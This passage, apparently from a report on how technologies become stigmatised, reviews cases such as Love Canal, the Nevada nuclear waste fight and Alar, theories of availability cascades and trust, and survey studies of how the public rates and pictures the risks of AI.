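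One likely reason is that each drug has its own name, and a pharmacist can take it off the shelf and leave the others there. Patients also had good reasons to keep taking medicines, and most still trusted their doctors. They couldn't know whether the next new drug had a similar fault, but they could leave that question to someone else.

The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, is a milder example. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle and could rupture in a rear-end collision. In 1978 a California jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million, and Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz later pointed out that several competitors had put their tanks in a similar place, but the blame stayed with the Pinto. Stigma can therefore be too narrow as well as too broad.

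### Seven conditions, and too few cases

These comparisons suggest seven conditions that may help stigma spread. They are hypotheses, and each has at least one awkward case:

| Condition | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe things share a label | Clothes from Goiás sold again once sellers changed the labels | Patients accept scans from hospital departments called "nuclear medicine" |
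| Users cannot detect the harm | Caesium in Goiânia | Radon, which many homeowners ignore |
| Users cannot easily tell safe members from unsafe ones | Apples with and without Alar looked the same | Fukushima tested every bag of its rice, but its food still sold at a discount |
| People read accidents as signals | Three Mile Island | European opposition to GM crops, which grew without an accident |
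| Bad images already exist | Nuclear waste | X-rays, which also began as mysterious and sometimes deadly rays |
| The personal benefit is weak | The first GM crops | mRNA vaccines, which protected the people who took them |
| People distrust the managers | The Department of Energy's planned waste store | Ford, whose next small car sold very well |

Nuclear medicine, radon, X-rays and Ford suggest that a shared label, undetectable harm, bad images or distrust alone is not enough to make stigma spread. Fukushima's rice, European GM food and the mRNA vaccines suggest that stigma can spread without undetectable harm, without bad images or without distrust. The conditions may work only in combination, or some may matter much more than others.

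We have too few cases to tell which of the seven conditions matter most. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and we have about a dozen examples. The conditions also tend to occur together. Nuclear power meets nearly all of them, so its history is consistent with almost any theory of what matters most. And people remember these examples because something dramatic happened, so the sample leaves out technologies that briefly got bad press and then carried on as before.

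The two main comparisons, nuclear power with X-rays and GM crops with insulin, are also flawed because both compare a non-medical use with a medical one. A patient has a doctor, an illness and often no good alternative, and the comparisons cannot show which of these explains the lower stigma of medical uses.

Smoke detectors and irradiated food provide a little more evidence. Many household smoke detectors contain americium, a radioactive metal made in reactors, yet people hang them outside their children's bedrooms. No doctor is involved, but the detector protects the household, and the word "radioactive" appears in small print. Food irradiated to kill bacteria does not become radioactive and could not cause a nuclear disaster, but American shops sell little of it, and the law requires a label saying it was irradiated. Both cases suggest that personal benefit and labeling matter. Cost and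 habit could also explain them, so a better test would change one condition at a time, as researchers have begun to do in experiments on whether people blame one AI system for another's failure.

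## Is stigma a mistake, and what can limit it?

The case for limiting a stigma depends partly on whether people are wrong to avoid the stigmatized thing. Some legal scholars and economists see stigma as a costly error that publicity makes worse. Many psychologists and sociologists see it as a fair response to dangers that other people impose, manage badly or conceal.

### The case that it is a mistake

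Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how a society can come to fear a minor danger even if nobody in it behaves foolishly. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. Examples come to mind more easily when other people keep mentioning them. Some people know little about the danger and take their neighbours' concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet or join in to win their neighbours' approval. Both groups help the talk spread, which makes the danger seem more plausible to the next person. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade.

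Suppose two residents with vague worries sign a petition against a landfill. A third resident leans slightly towards thinking the landfill is safe, but she assumes the other two know something she doesn't, so she signs too. A fourth resident sees three signatures, although only two of the signers had worries of their own.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood that grew up around a site where the Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste by 1953. Local newspapers reported residents' fears in the late 1970s, and resident Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours and kept the story in the national news. In 1980, someone leaked a study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it. That May, President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 families, in addition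 to 239 the state had already agreed to move. The same year, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Scientists later rejected the chromosome study, and Kuran and Sunstein wrote that follow-up research had found no abnormal health trends among residents.

Sunstein has also argued that people give little weight to the probability of an outcome that frightens them. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description was vivid, they offered about the same amount even if the risk was ten times higher. In another experiment, the payment people wanted for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock did not depend on whether its probability was 1% or 100%.

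Avoiding one danger can also expose people to another, as Sunstein (2005) pointed out in *Precautions against What?* After Germany closed reactors in response to Fukushima, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

The cascade theory's weak point is that true warnings can spread the same way as false ones, so tracing an alarm to a cascade does not show that the alarm is mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that publicity campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Love Canal is also a less clear case than it seemed in 1999. State researchers reported in 2011 that women living in the area before the evacuation had more premature births than expected, though the numbers were small.

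### The case that it is fair

In his 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic wrote that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. He thought the public was wise to care about who chose the risk and who gets the benefit, as well as how many people die. Two nuclear waste stores that would cause the same number of deaths are not equally acceptable if one town volunteered and Congress overruled the other's objections. Slovic and colleagues therefore treated stigma in Nevada as a symptom of an unfair way of choosing sites. They wanted Congress to guarantee that no community would be forced to accept a nuclear waste store.

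The public also had good reasons to distrust the Department of Energy. In December 1993, the department admitted that it and its predecessors had kept almost a fifth of the country's 1,051 nuclear tests secret, according to the Council of State Governments' *Public Involvement in Radioactive Waste Management Decisions* (1994). The department later disclosed that government researchers had exposed hundreds of Americans to radiation in experiments, many without their knowledge. An official task force on the waste programme concluded that distrust of the department was "not irrational".

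The sociologist Brian Wynne documented a similar loss of trust among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986, rain deposited caesium from Chernobyl on their hills, and the government stopped them from selling sheep for what it said would be three weeks. Its scientists had relied on research into lowland soils, where caesium binds to the clay, but in the farmers' acid, peaty soils the grass kept absorbing it. The last restrictions ended in 2012. The farmers were right to doubt the scientists' confidence, even though they knew less physics.

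Unfairness and bad management are good reasons to oppose a waste store, but they do not justify turning away a hotel guest from Goiânia. Stigma often does the most harm to people who had the least control over the hazard. Robin Gregory and Terre Satterfield, who sympathised with public concerns, argued in 2002 that researchers should study how stigmatised communities experience stigma, as well as how outsiders perceive the risk. The public's indifference to radon is also hard to justify.

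The two sides recommend different reforms. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect civil servants from sudden public pressure and to require peer review and cost-benefit analysis before the government acts on an alarm. Slovic and his colleagues wanted the public to have more say. These proposals are partly compatible, since a government could ask for a town's consent and still check whether the danger is large enough to justify the spending.

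Whether stigma is a mistake can depend on what people thought they were buying. In 1990, bottles of Perrier mineral water turned out to contain traces of benzene, a carcinogen, because the company had used dirty filters. American regulators judged that the water posed no health risk, but Perrier withdrew it worldwide and lost half its share of the American market for imported mineral water within a year. Customers overreacted if only illness counts, but they had been paying a high price for purity and had learned that Perrier was careless about it.

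### When stigma does useful work

Stigma can punish carelessness that the law misses. A company that expects to lose its customers after a scandal has a reason to spend money on safety, even if no inspector is likely to visit.

Avoidance can also reduce a hazard before anyone has proved it exists. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases used in many spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and manufacturers began to change their products before the government banned most aerosol uses of the gases in 1978. Scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, and waiting for that evidence would have meant releasing much more of the gases.

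In both cases, producers could escape the penalty by becoming safer. A stigma is overbroad when becoming safer doesn't help. During the Alar scare, for example, even growers who had never used the chemical lost sales. Overbroad stigma can even make an industry less safe, because a company that reports a small leak may suffer more than one that hides it. Stigma also stops being useful when it continues long after the danger has gone, or drives people to a more dangerous substitute.

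But an early warning cannot always be precise. Around 1990, the American government proposed listing glass-wool insulation as a substance "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer. According to Kunreuther and Slovic, manufacturers objected that the evidence came from surgically implanting huge quantities of fibres in animals, whereas people breathe them in. The government listed glass wool in 1994, then narrowed the entry in 2011 to certain inhalable fibres that persist in the lungs. The first warning covered too much, but if the government had waited until it could identify the dangerous fibres, workers would have had no warning for years.

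### Preventing the events that trigger stigma

In their 1999 paper, Kunreuther and Slovic proposed four ways to limit stigma: prevent the events that trigger it, reduce perceived risk, educate the media, and reduce the resulting losses. To prevent triggering events, they wanted companies and regulators to count secondary impacts when deciding how much to spend on safety.

Suppose ten companies run a country's nuclear plants, and a safety upgrade for all of them costs $40 million. Over the plants' remaining life, the upgrade would cut the chance of a contained accident from 2% to 1%. Such an accident would do $1 billion of direct harm, including repairs, cleanup and any illness. It would also cause $9 billion of secondary impacts, such as cancelled plants and more expensive electricity. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores interest:

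| | Direct harm only | Secondary impacts included |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an accident | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected saving from a 1-point lower chance | $10 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the upgrade | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net result | Loss of $30 million | Gain of $60 million |

The upgrade is worth buying if secondary impacts would exceed $3 billion, but the companies might not buy it voluntarily. Each would pay $4 million to lower the chance of an accident at its own plants by 0.1 percentage points. If the companies share the secondary impacts equally, an accident would cost the company that had it $1.9 billion, so its expected saving from the upgrade is only $1.9 million. Much of the benefit would go to the other companies, which is an argument for industry-wide rules when an accident at one company damages them all.

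The method has two difficulties. Some secondary impacts are not losses to society, since a shopper who gives up apples may buy pears from another farmer. Counting the costs of fear also directs money towards the hazards that frighten people most, when the same $40 million might save more lives elsewhere. Kunreuther and Slovic acknowledged in a 1997 draft of the paper that researchers needed better ways to predict these costs. The evidence for prevention is therefore mostly the size of past losses, rather than cases where companies avoided stigma.

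### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

Kunreuther and Slovic thought that the best way to reduce perceived risk was to build trust, which is hard because bad news affects trust more than good news does. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle in 1993 and suggested several reasons for it. Accidents and lies are definite events, but people hardly notice a day when nothing goes wrong. People also give bad events more weight and tend to find sources of bad news more credible. Once they distrust someone, that distrust affects how they interpret later events.

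His evidence came from the study that compared reports of good and bad health near a nuclear plant. The 103 college students in the study rated 45 invented reports in all. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed their answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad reports lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good ones raised it by 3.07.

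The students may have reacted more strongly to bad news because they already disliked nuclear power. To check this, Eiser and White gave people six good-news and six bad-news reports about either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, and good news did for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food. People with clear opinions interpreted the news to fit those opinions, but bad news still had more effect than good news among the undecided. The asymmetry therefore seems real, but weaker and less general than Slovic's first results suggested.

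Existing trust can also survive bad news. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who trusted an industry beforehand still trusted it more than others did after hearing good or bad reports. Eiser surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl disaster, and again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power grew only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

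Eiser and White also found that lasting policies, such as careful selection and training of staff, built more trust than single good events. These are the average changes in trust in nuclear managers, on different scales in the two studies:

| Type of report | Slovic's data (−7 to +7) | Follow-up study (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Good event | +2.50 | +0.83 |
| Good policy | +3.64 | +1.69 |
| Bad event | −5.10 | −1.55 |
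| Bad policy | −4.35 | −1.68 |

In the follow-up study, a good policy raised trust about as much as a bad policy lowered it. This suggests that managers should adopt binding rules instead of advertising their successes. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents similarly thought it important to label GM food, consult the public and make companies liable for damage. But all these reports were hypothetical, and people may be less impressed by a new policy from a company that has already broken its promises.

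### The nuclear industry's campaign in Nevada

In October 1991, the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, began advertising on television in Nevada to win support for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste store. *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), a critical account of the campaign, describes an advertisement in which a train rammed a truck carrying a waste container, to show that the container would survive. The industry also planned to hire local reporters to present its case to other journalists, and to train government scientists as a "scientific truth response team".

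Three weeks later, the industry's pollsters found that 72.4% of Nevadans had seen the advertisements. Of those viewers, fewer than 15% said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the waste store, while 32% said they had become less supportive. Someone then leaked the campaign's plans, embarrassing an industry official who had testified that the campaign's only purpose was to inform and educate. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied each new advertisement, and a restaurant put one of its tomatoes through the same crash tests as the waste containers. In a university survey in June 1992, 3.3% of respondents said the advertisements had increased their trust in the waste programme, while almost 41% said the advertisements had reduced it.

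These figures may exaggerate the damage, because people who already opposed the store could say out of annoyance that the advertisements had turned them further against it. In the November poll, 73.8% said they would vote against the store, almost exactly the same share as before the campaign. The campaign failed to persuade Nevadans, but it may not have increased opposition.

In *The Nevada initiative*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) blamed the failure on the managers' misunderstanding of the dispute, their covert attempt to manipulate opinion and, above all, the public's lack of trust in them. Film of an intact container could not address doubts about whether the government would report a leak, or the objection that Nevada had never agreed to take the waste.

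Wording can still affect fear. Kunreuther and Slovic described two ways to report the same animal tests of a chemical. One is to give a person's chance of cancer as about one in a million. The other is to say that the chemical caused cancer in animals only at doses more than 250,000 times what the person will consume. Iain Purchase and Slovic found that people perceived more risk when they read the probability. Scientists often cannot tell from such tests whether a tiny dose carries a tiny risk or none, so neither wording is clearly the correct one. A company that always picks the more soothing version may also lose trust when people notice, so giving both seems safer.

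### Educating the media

Kunreuther and Slovic hoped that journalists who understood stigma would consider the losses a story might cause. They cited no trial in which training journalists reduced stigma, and they expected journalists to resist, since warning the public is part of their job.

There is better evidence that the content of news stories affects fear. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues had people read invented news stories about a local hazard. Readers perceived more risk when a story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy than when it reported neither. But a good journalist would report an angry meeting, so the agency could do more than the journalist to change the story, by answering residents' concerns before the meeting.

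Denials may not help. In a 1981 experiment that Kunreuther and Slovic cited, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues found that even saying that someone was not using drugs could damage that person's image. Lawsuits have not worked well either. Courts rejected claims by apple growers against CBS over Alar and by Texas cattle producers against Oprah Winfrey, who had criticised beef on her programme. Laws that made such claims easier to win might prevent some false alarms, but they would also discourage reporters from publishing true warnings before the proof is complete.

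### Insurance and compensation

Insurance works best when people mainly fear a financial loss. Kunreuther and Slovic gave the example of land that might be contaminated. Suppose a plot would sell for $1 million if it were known to be clean, but it has a 10% chance of needing a $2 million cleanup. The expected cleanup cost is $200,000, so a buyer who cares only about average returns should pay $800,000. If the best offer is $500,000, the $300,000 gap is a measure of stigma, though it also includes ordinary caution about a large loss. An insurer that covers many plots might take on the risk for $250,000, and the buyer could then pay up to $750,000.

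Cheap insurance may also reassure people that a facility is safe. But the signal can be ambiguous. A 1957 American law limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to $560 million. People could take this to mean that a disaster would not cost much more, or that insurers were too frightened to cover the full cost.

Companies can also guarantee house prices. In 1990, Champion International, a paper company, promised to compensate people living within two miles of its new landfill if they sold their homes for less because of it. Kunreuther and Slovic thought the scheme sensible, but had no information on how it had worked.

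Surveys suggest that direct compensation wins support for unpopular but familiar facilities, and does much less for nuclear waste:

| Proposed facility and respondents | Would accept it without benefits | Would accept it with benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Landfill, Tennessee | At most 30% | 56 to 63% |
| Landfill, United States | 25% | 50% |
| Prison, United States | 29% | 51% |
| Hazardous waste incinerator, United States | 15% | 32% |
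| Nuclear waste store, United States | 10% | 14% |
| Nuclear waste store, Nevada (1987) | 27% | 26 to 30% |
| Nuclear waste store, near Hanford, Washington | 60% | 51% |
| Nuclear waste store, Wolfenschiessen, Switzerland | 51% | 25% |

The Swiss residents who refused compensation overwhelmingly said that nobody could bribe them. The offer of money may also have made the store seem more dangerous, or made accepting it feel like a sale rather than a civic duty. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) found that acceptance depended mainly on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy. A yearly payment to current residents doesn't address either concern.

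Kunreuther and Slovic suggested offering communities independent inspections and the power to shut a facility down, though they warned that even these measures might not be enough for nuclear waste. In 1990, three county commissioners in North Dakota applied for a federal grant to study whether their county might host a temporary storage site for the waste. Voters removed all three from office, even though the grant did not commit the county to anything.

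## How do people rate and picture the risks of AI?

Psychologists have only recently begun to study artificial intelligence with the rating scales they used for nuclear power and pesticides. The results depend heavily on what people take "AI" to mean, since the term covers both a chatbot that drafts emails and a future system that nobody can switch off. Most ratings so far concern something closer to the chatbot.

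### Generative AI among other digital threats

The closest match to the classic studies comes from Italy. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had 300 workers, about half of them in information technology (IT), rate seven digital hazards. One was generative AI, which the researchers defined as AI that produces original content such as text and images. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, so participants were judging products they could already use.

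Participants first gave each hazard an overall risk rating from 1 to 7. They then rated it from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics, much like those of the 1978 study. Five of these made up a dread score: how uncontrollable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how terrifying it is, how fatal it is, and how little choice people have about it. The other four made up an unknown score: how delayed the effects are, how new the risk is, and how little workers and experts know about it. These are the averages:

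| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was the only hazard that participants rated above the midpoint of 4 on unknown risk. They dreaded it slightly more than phishing (fake messages meant to trick people into revealing passwords), but rated its overall risk more than two points lower.

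One likely reason is that phishing is a crime, whereas generative AI is a product the rater may find useful. People seem to subtract some of a technology's benefit from their rating of its risk, as Gregory and Mendelsohn found with older technologies. The dread score also includes the number of people exposed, which several earlier studies treated as a separate factor, so a very popular product can get a fairly high dread score even if few people find it terrifying.

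Across participants, dread of generative AI correlated with its perceived risk (0.47), accounting for 22% of the variance, close to the 20% that Sjöberg thought typical. The unknown score had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−0.05), so the workers who found AI most unfamiliar did not think it more dangerous than the others did.

Generative AI seemed unfamiliar even to people who knew a lot about computers. Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by the similarity of their ratings. The group with the most self-rated expertise, in which 29 of the 37 members worked in IT, gave generative AI an average unknown score of 4.07, compared with 1.98 to 2.93 for the other six hazards.

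### AI and nuclear power on the same scale

The Italian study did not include nuclear power. Hussain and colleagues included both AI and nuclear energy in the Basel Risk Norms, but their article analyses all the hazards together, and the separate scores for these two are only in a public dataset. They finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, several weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when most raters had probably never used a capable chatbot.

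WeLiveSecurity (2017), a computer security news site, described an earlier survey in which people rated AI, nuclear power and medical X-rays on the same scale, from "No risk at all" to "Very high risk". A single scale of overall risk cannot separate dread from unfamiliarity, and AI in 2017 was very different from AI today.

There seems to be no published comparison of AI and nuclear power on dread and unknown risk since ChatGPT appeared. We can make a rough one for dread using the 2013 American ratings, which include three of the five characteristics in the Italian dread score (dread, likely fatality and lack of choice). Nuclear power averaged about 5.4 on those three, and X-rays about 3.2. Generative AI's Italian dread score of 4.39 is roughly halfway between them. This is only a hint that people dread current AI products less than nuclear power, because the countries, years and participants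 differ and the Italian score includes two more characteristics.

### How much risk counts against benefit

A single rating of "AI" hides large differences between its uses. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore asked a representative sample of 1,100 Germans about 71 short statements on what AI might do in the next ten years. Some were modest, such as AI promoting innovation, and others were speculative, such as AI considering humans a threat. Each participant rated a random 15 of the statements on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it would be for the participant, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

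Participants thought many of the developments were likely, but often saw them as having high risks and limited benefits. When the researchers averaged the answers for each development, perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variance in how good or bad participants thought the developments were. Perceived likelihood was not significantly related to how good or bad they thought a development was.

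The 96.4% is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from averages and because asking whether something is useful is much like asking whether it is good. The weights in the analysis are more informative. Benefit was weighted 0.710 and risk −0.504, so a development that seemed one step riskier had to seem about 0.7 steps more useful to get the same overall rating.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, compared the public with 119 academic experts on AI, using the same 71 statements. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful. They also gave risk a third of the weight they gave benefit, compared with half among the public. The public's figure was 0.7 in the other article, although the two public samples were almost the same size and probably overlap, so the exact weight seems to depend on the analysis. In both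 articles, people gave benefit more weight than risk.

In *Rating the Risks*, the experts' judgements closely followed estimates of annual deaths. No such estimates exist for most of these 71 developments, so it is harder to say whether experts or the public are more accurate. Sjöberg's warning about specialists also applies, since people who have chosen to work on AI may be reluctant to think badly of it.

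Medical uses of AI do not seem to have the advantage that medical uses of radiation and genetic engineering had. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found that the social risk and the social value people see in AI are inversely related, and according to Brauner and colleagues, participants in that study saw medical applications as particularly risky. Brauner and colleagues also cite research finding that people often consider AI more beneficial in healthcare than in other fields. Both findings may hold because people want better diagnoses but do not want a machine to make them.

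Attitudes also vary by country. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2021 survey in which Kelley and others questioned more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was common in the United States, Canada and Australia, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited.

### Four groups of Americans

National averages can also hide groups of people who think differently. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for such groups among 5,255 American adults from an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six of the nine questions they used measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and lost jobs. The other three covered excitement, trust and regulation.

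The researchers used latent class analysis, which assumes that a population contains a few types of people, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer then searches for the types that best explain the combinations of answers people actually gave. The researchers settled on four:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned about all six problems; 68% distrust AI with important decisions |
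| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | The highest levels of concern |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned about all six problems |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread; 44% more excited than concerned |

People in the "Extreme Alarm" group were extremely concerned about things like privacy and impersonation. None of the nine questions mentioned a catastrophe or a loss of human control, so the name doesn't describe their views on either. The number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. The model fitted the data better with each group the researchers added, up to the maximum of seven they tried, but they rejected the five-group version because its smallest group would have contained only 1.5% of the sample.

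People who were more concerned about AI also thought speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers were worse problems where they lived. Rafe and colleagues took this as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory, which holds that a person's worldview shapes their fears across many hazards. A simpler explanation is that some people worry more about everything, or tend to pick the strongest answer on any questionnaire. Either way, people who report high concern about AI may not be singling it out.

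### What AI brings to mind

There seems to be no word-association study of AI like the ones about Nevada, but there is a large study of metaphors. In 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025, *From tools to thieves*) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They collected 11,790 metaphors, after removing 276 answers that appeared to be written by ChatGPT.

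A computer grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged these groups into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. They then measured how human each answer made AI seem, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is much more probable than "It is a teacher", so calling AI a teacher makes it seem more human. They also scored each answer for how warm (friendly and trustworthy) and how competent it made AI sound.

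The average answer's computed score for human-likeness rose 34% over the period, and its score for warmth rose 41%. These percentages measure changes in the scores, not in the share of Americans who see AI as friendly. They suggest that people were starting to think of AI less as a machine and more as a companion or helper.

Together with the scores, the metaphors explained 21% of the variance in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variance in their willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less. Comparing it to a god was also among the strongest predictors, but of higher trust, so people can picture AI as very powerful without fearing it.

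The wording of the question probably made the answers friendlier. Participants had to give the best metaphor for how AI works, which encouraged them to explain it. Asking for the first thing that came to mind might have produced more fears. Participants also didn't rate their own metaphors as good or bad, and a computed warmth score is a weaker measure of feeling than the ratings in the Nevada studies.

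News coverage seems to have moved in the other direction. Brauner and colleagues summarise a 2017 analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles, which found more optimism than pessimism about AI but growing concern about losing control of it. A later study found that headlines became more negative after ChatGPT's release. People can easily come to think of their own chatbot as friendly while reading more negative news about AI in general.

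Many people's image of AI also came from sources other than AI products. In a British study that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published in 2019, a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots. The study also asked about eight common stories about what AI might do, half of them hopeful. Respondents felt more hope than concern about only two, including the idea that AI could make life easier.

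### Why people use what they worry about

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

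Other polls in 2026 gave similar results. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63% of the 5,119 adults in Pew's February survey thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May. The questions differed, so the higher figure in May does not show that opinion changed.

Meanwhile, AI use has grown quickly. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never use it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%.

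Both use of AI and worry about it have grown. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In the same poll, 48% used AI at least once a month, up 6 points since June. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* also reported rising use and worsening opinions of AI in March 2026.

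Some people who use chatbots must also worry about AI. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, at least 12% do both. The overlap is probably much larger, because younger people use AI more and also worry more. In the Pew survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Among those under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Earlier research summarised by Rafe and colleagues had found that older people were more concerned, but these figures show that growing up with a technology does not guarantee that people will be relaxed about it.

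Many people seem to find AI useful for themselves but worry about its effect on society. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting AI to be bad for them and 23% expecting it to be good. Sjöberg had found a similar gap for most other risks.

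Refusing to use AI would also do little to prevent what people fear. During the Alar scare, a parent could protect a child by not buying apples. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, worries that self-driving trucks will take his job. Giving up chatbots would not make that less likely. Some people also have limited choice about using AI. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work, and 60% of all adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above results.

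People may also fail to connect a general worry with a particular product. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly computer science or data science students at one American university. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. They also judged ten realistic products, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits or a platform that ranks job applicants, without being told each product's risk. They were considerably more concerned about the named risks than about the products that carried them.

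Students specialising in AI were more concerned about the named risks but also more willing to use the products. Perhaps they understood the products well enough to judge them safe, but they were less likely to recognise the risks in the scenarios. The sample was small and far from typical of the public. Still, the results suggest that the same person can respond quite differently to a poll about "AI" and a decision about one useful app.

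These findings don't rule out that worry reduces use. About half of American adults still did not use chatbots in February 2026, and use might have grown even faster if people had been less worried.

### Everyday products and loss of control

Polls about AI usually combine opinions about current products with opinions about systems that do not exist yet. The table below separates everyday AI products from the possible loss of human control over far more capable systems. "Survey" marks placements supported by some survey evidence, and "inference" marks those based on reasoning about the hazard.

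| Characteristic | Everyday AI products | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | Moderate (survey) | Very high, by definition (inference) |
| Dreaded | Moderate (survey) | Probably high (inference) |
| Catastrophic and fatal | Low for most uses (inference) | Very high in the worst cases (inference) |
| Unfair | Fairly high (survey) | Probably high (inference) |
| A threat to future generations | Unclear (inference) | High (inference) |
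| Involuntary | Mixed (inference) | Very high (inference) |
| Hard to observe | Fairly high (survey) | Probably high (inference) |
| Delayed | Mixed (inference) | Probably high (inference) |
| New | High (survey) | High, though the idea is old (inference) |
| Poorly understood | Fairly high (survey) | High (inference) |

Even for everyday products, the evidence is thin. Carbone and colleagues reported combined scores, so the placements for control and dread both rely on the same average of 4.39, and the placement for newness relies on the "unknown" score of 4.50. The evidence on fairness comes from the Fox News poll, in which 44% of voters expected AI to increase income inequality and 20% expected it to reduce inequality. On whether people can observe the hazard, Brauner and colleagues cite 2023 Pew research in which only a small percentage of Americans could correctly identify AI in everyday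 situations.

Wider use of AI has not made people feel much better informed about it. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that in April 2025, 47% of adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and in March 2026, 45% did.

There seem to be no published ratings of dread and unknown risk for loss of control. The nearest evidence is about how many people think of AI as a possible catastrophe. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, described a 2023 poll in which people chose from a list of possible threats. About 17% selected AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. The Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100 without giving them a list, and only about 7% mentioned AI. These figures do not fill the gap in the psychometric studies, partly because nuclear war is a different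 hazard from nuclear power.

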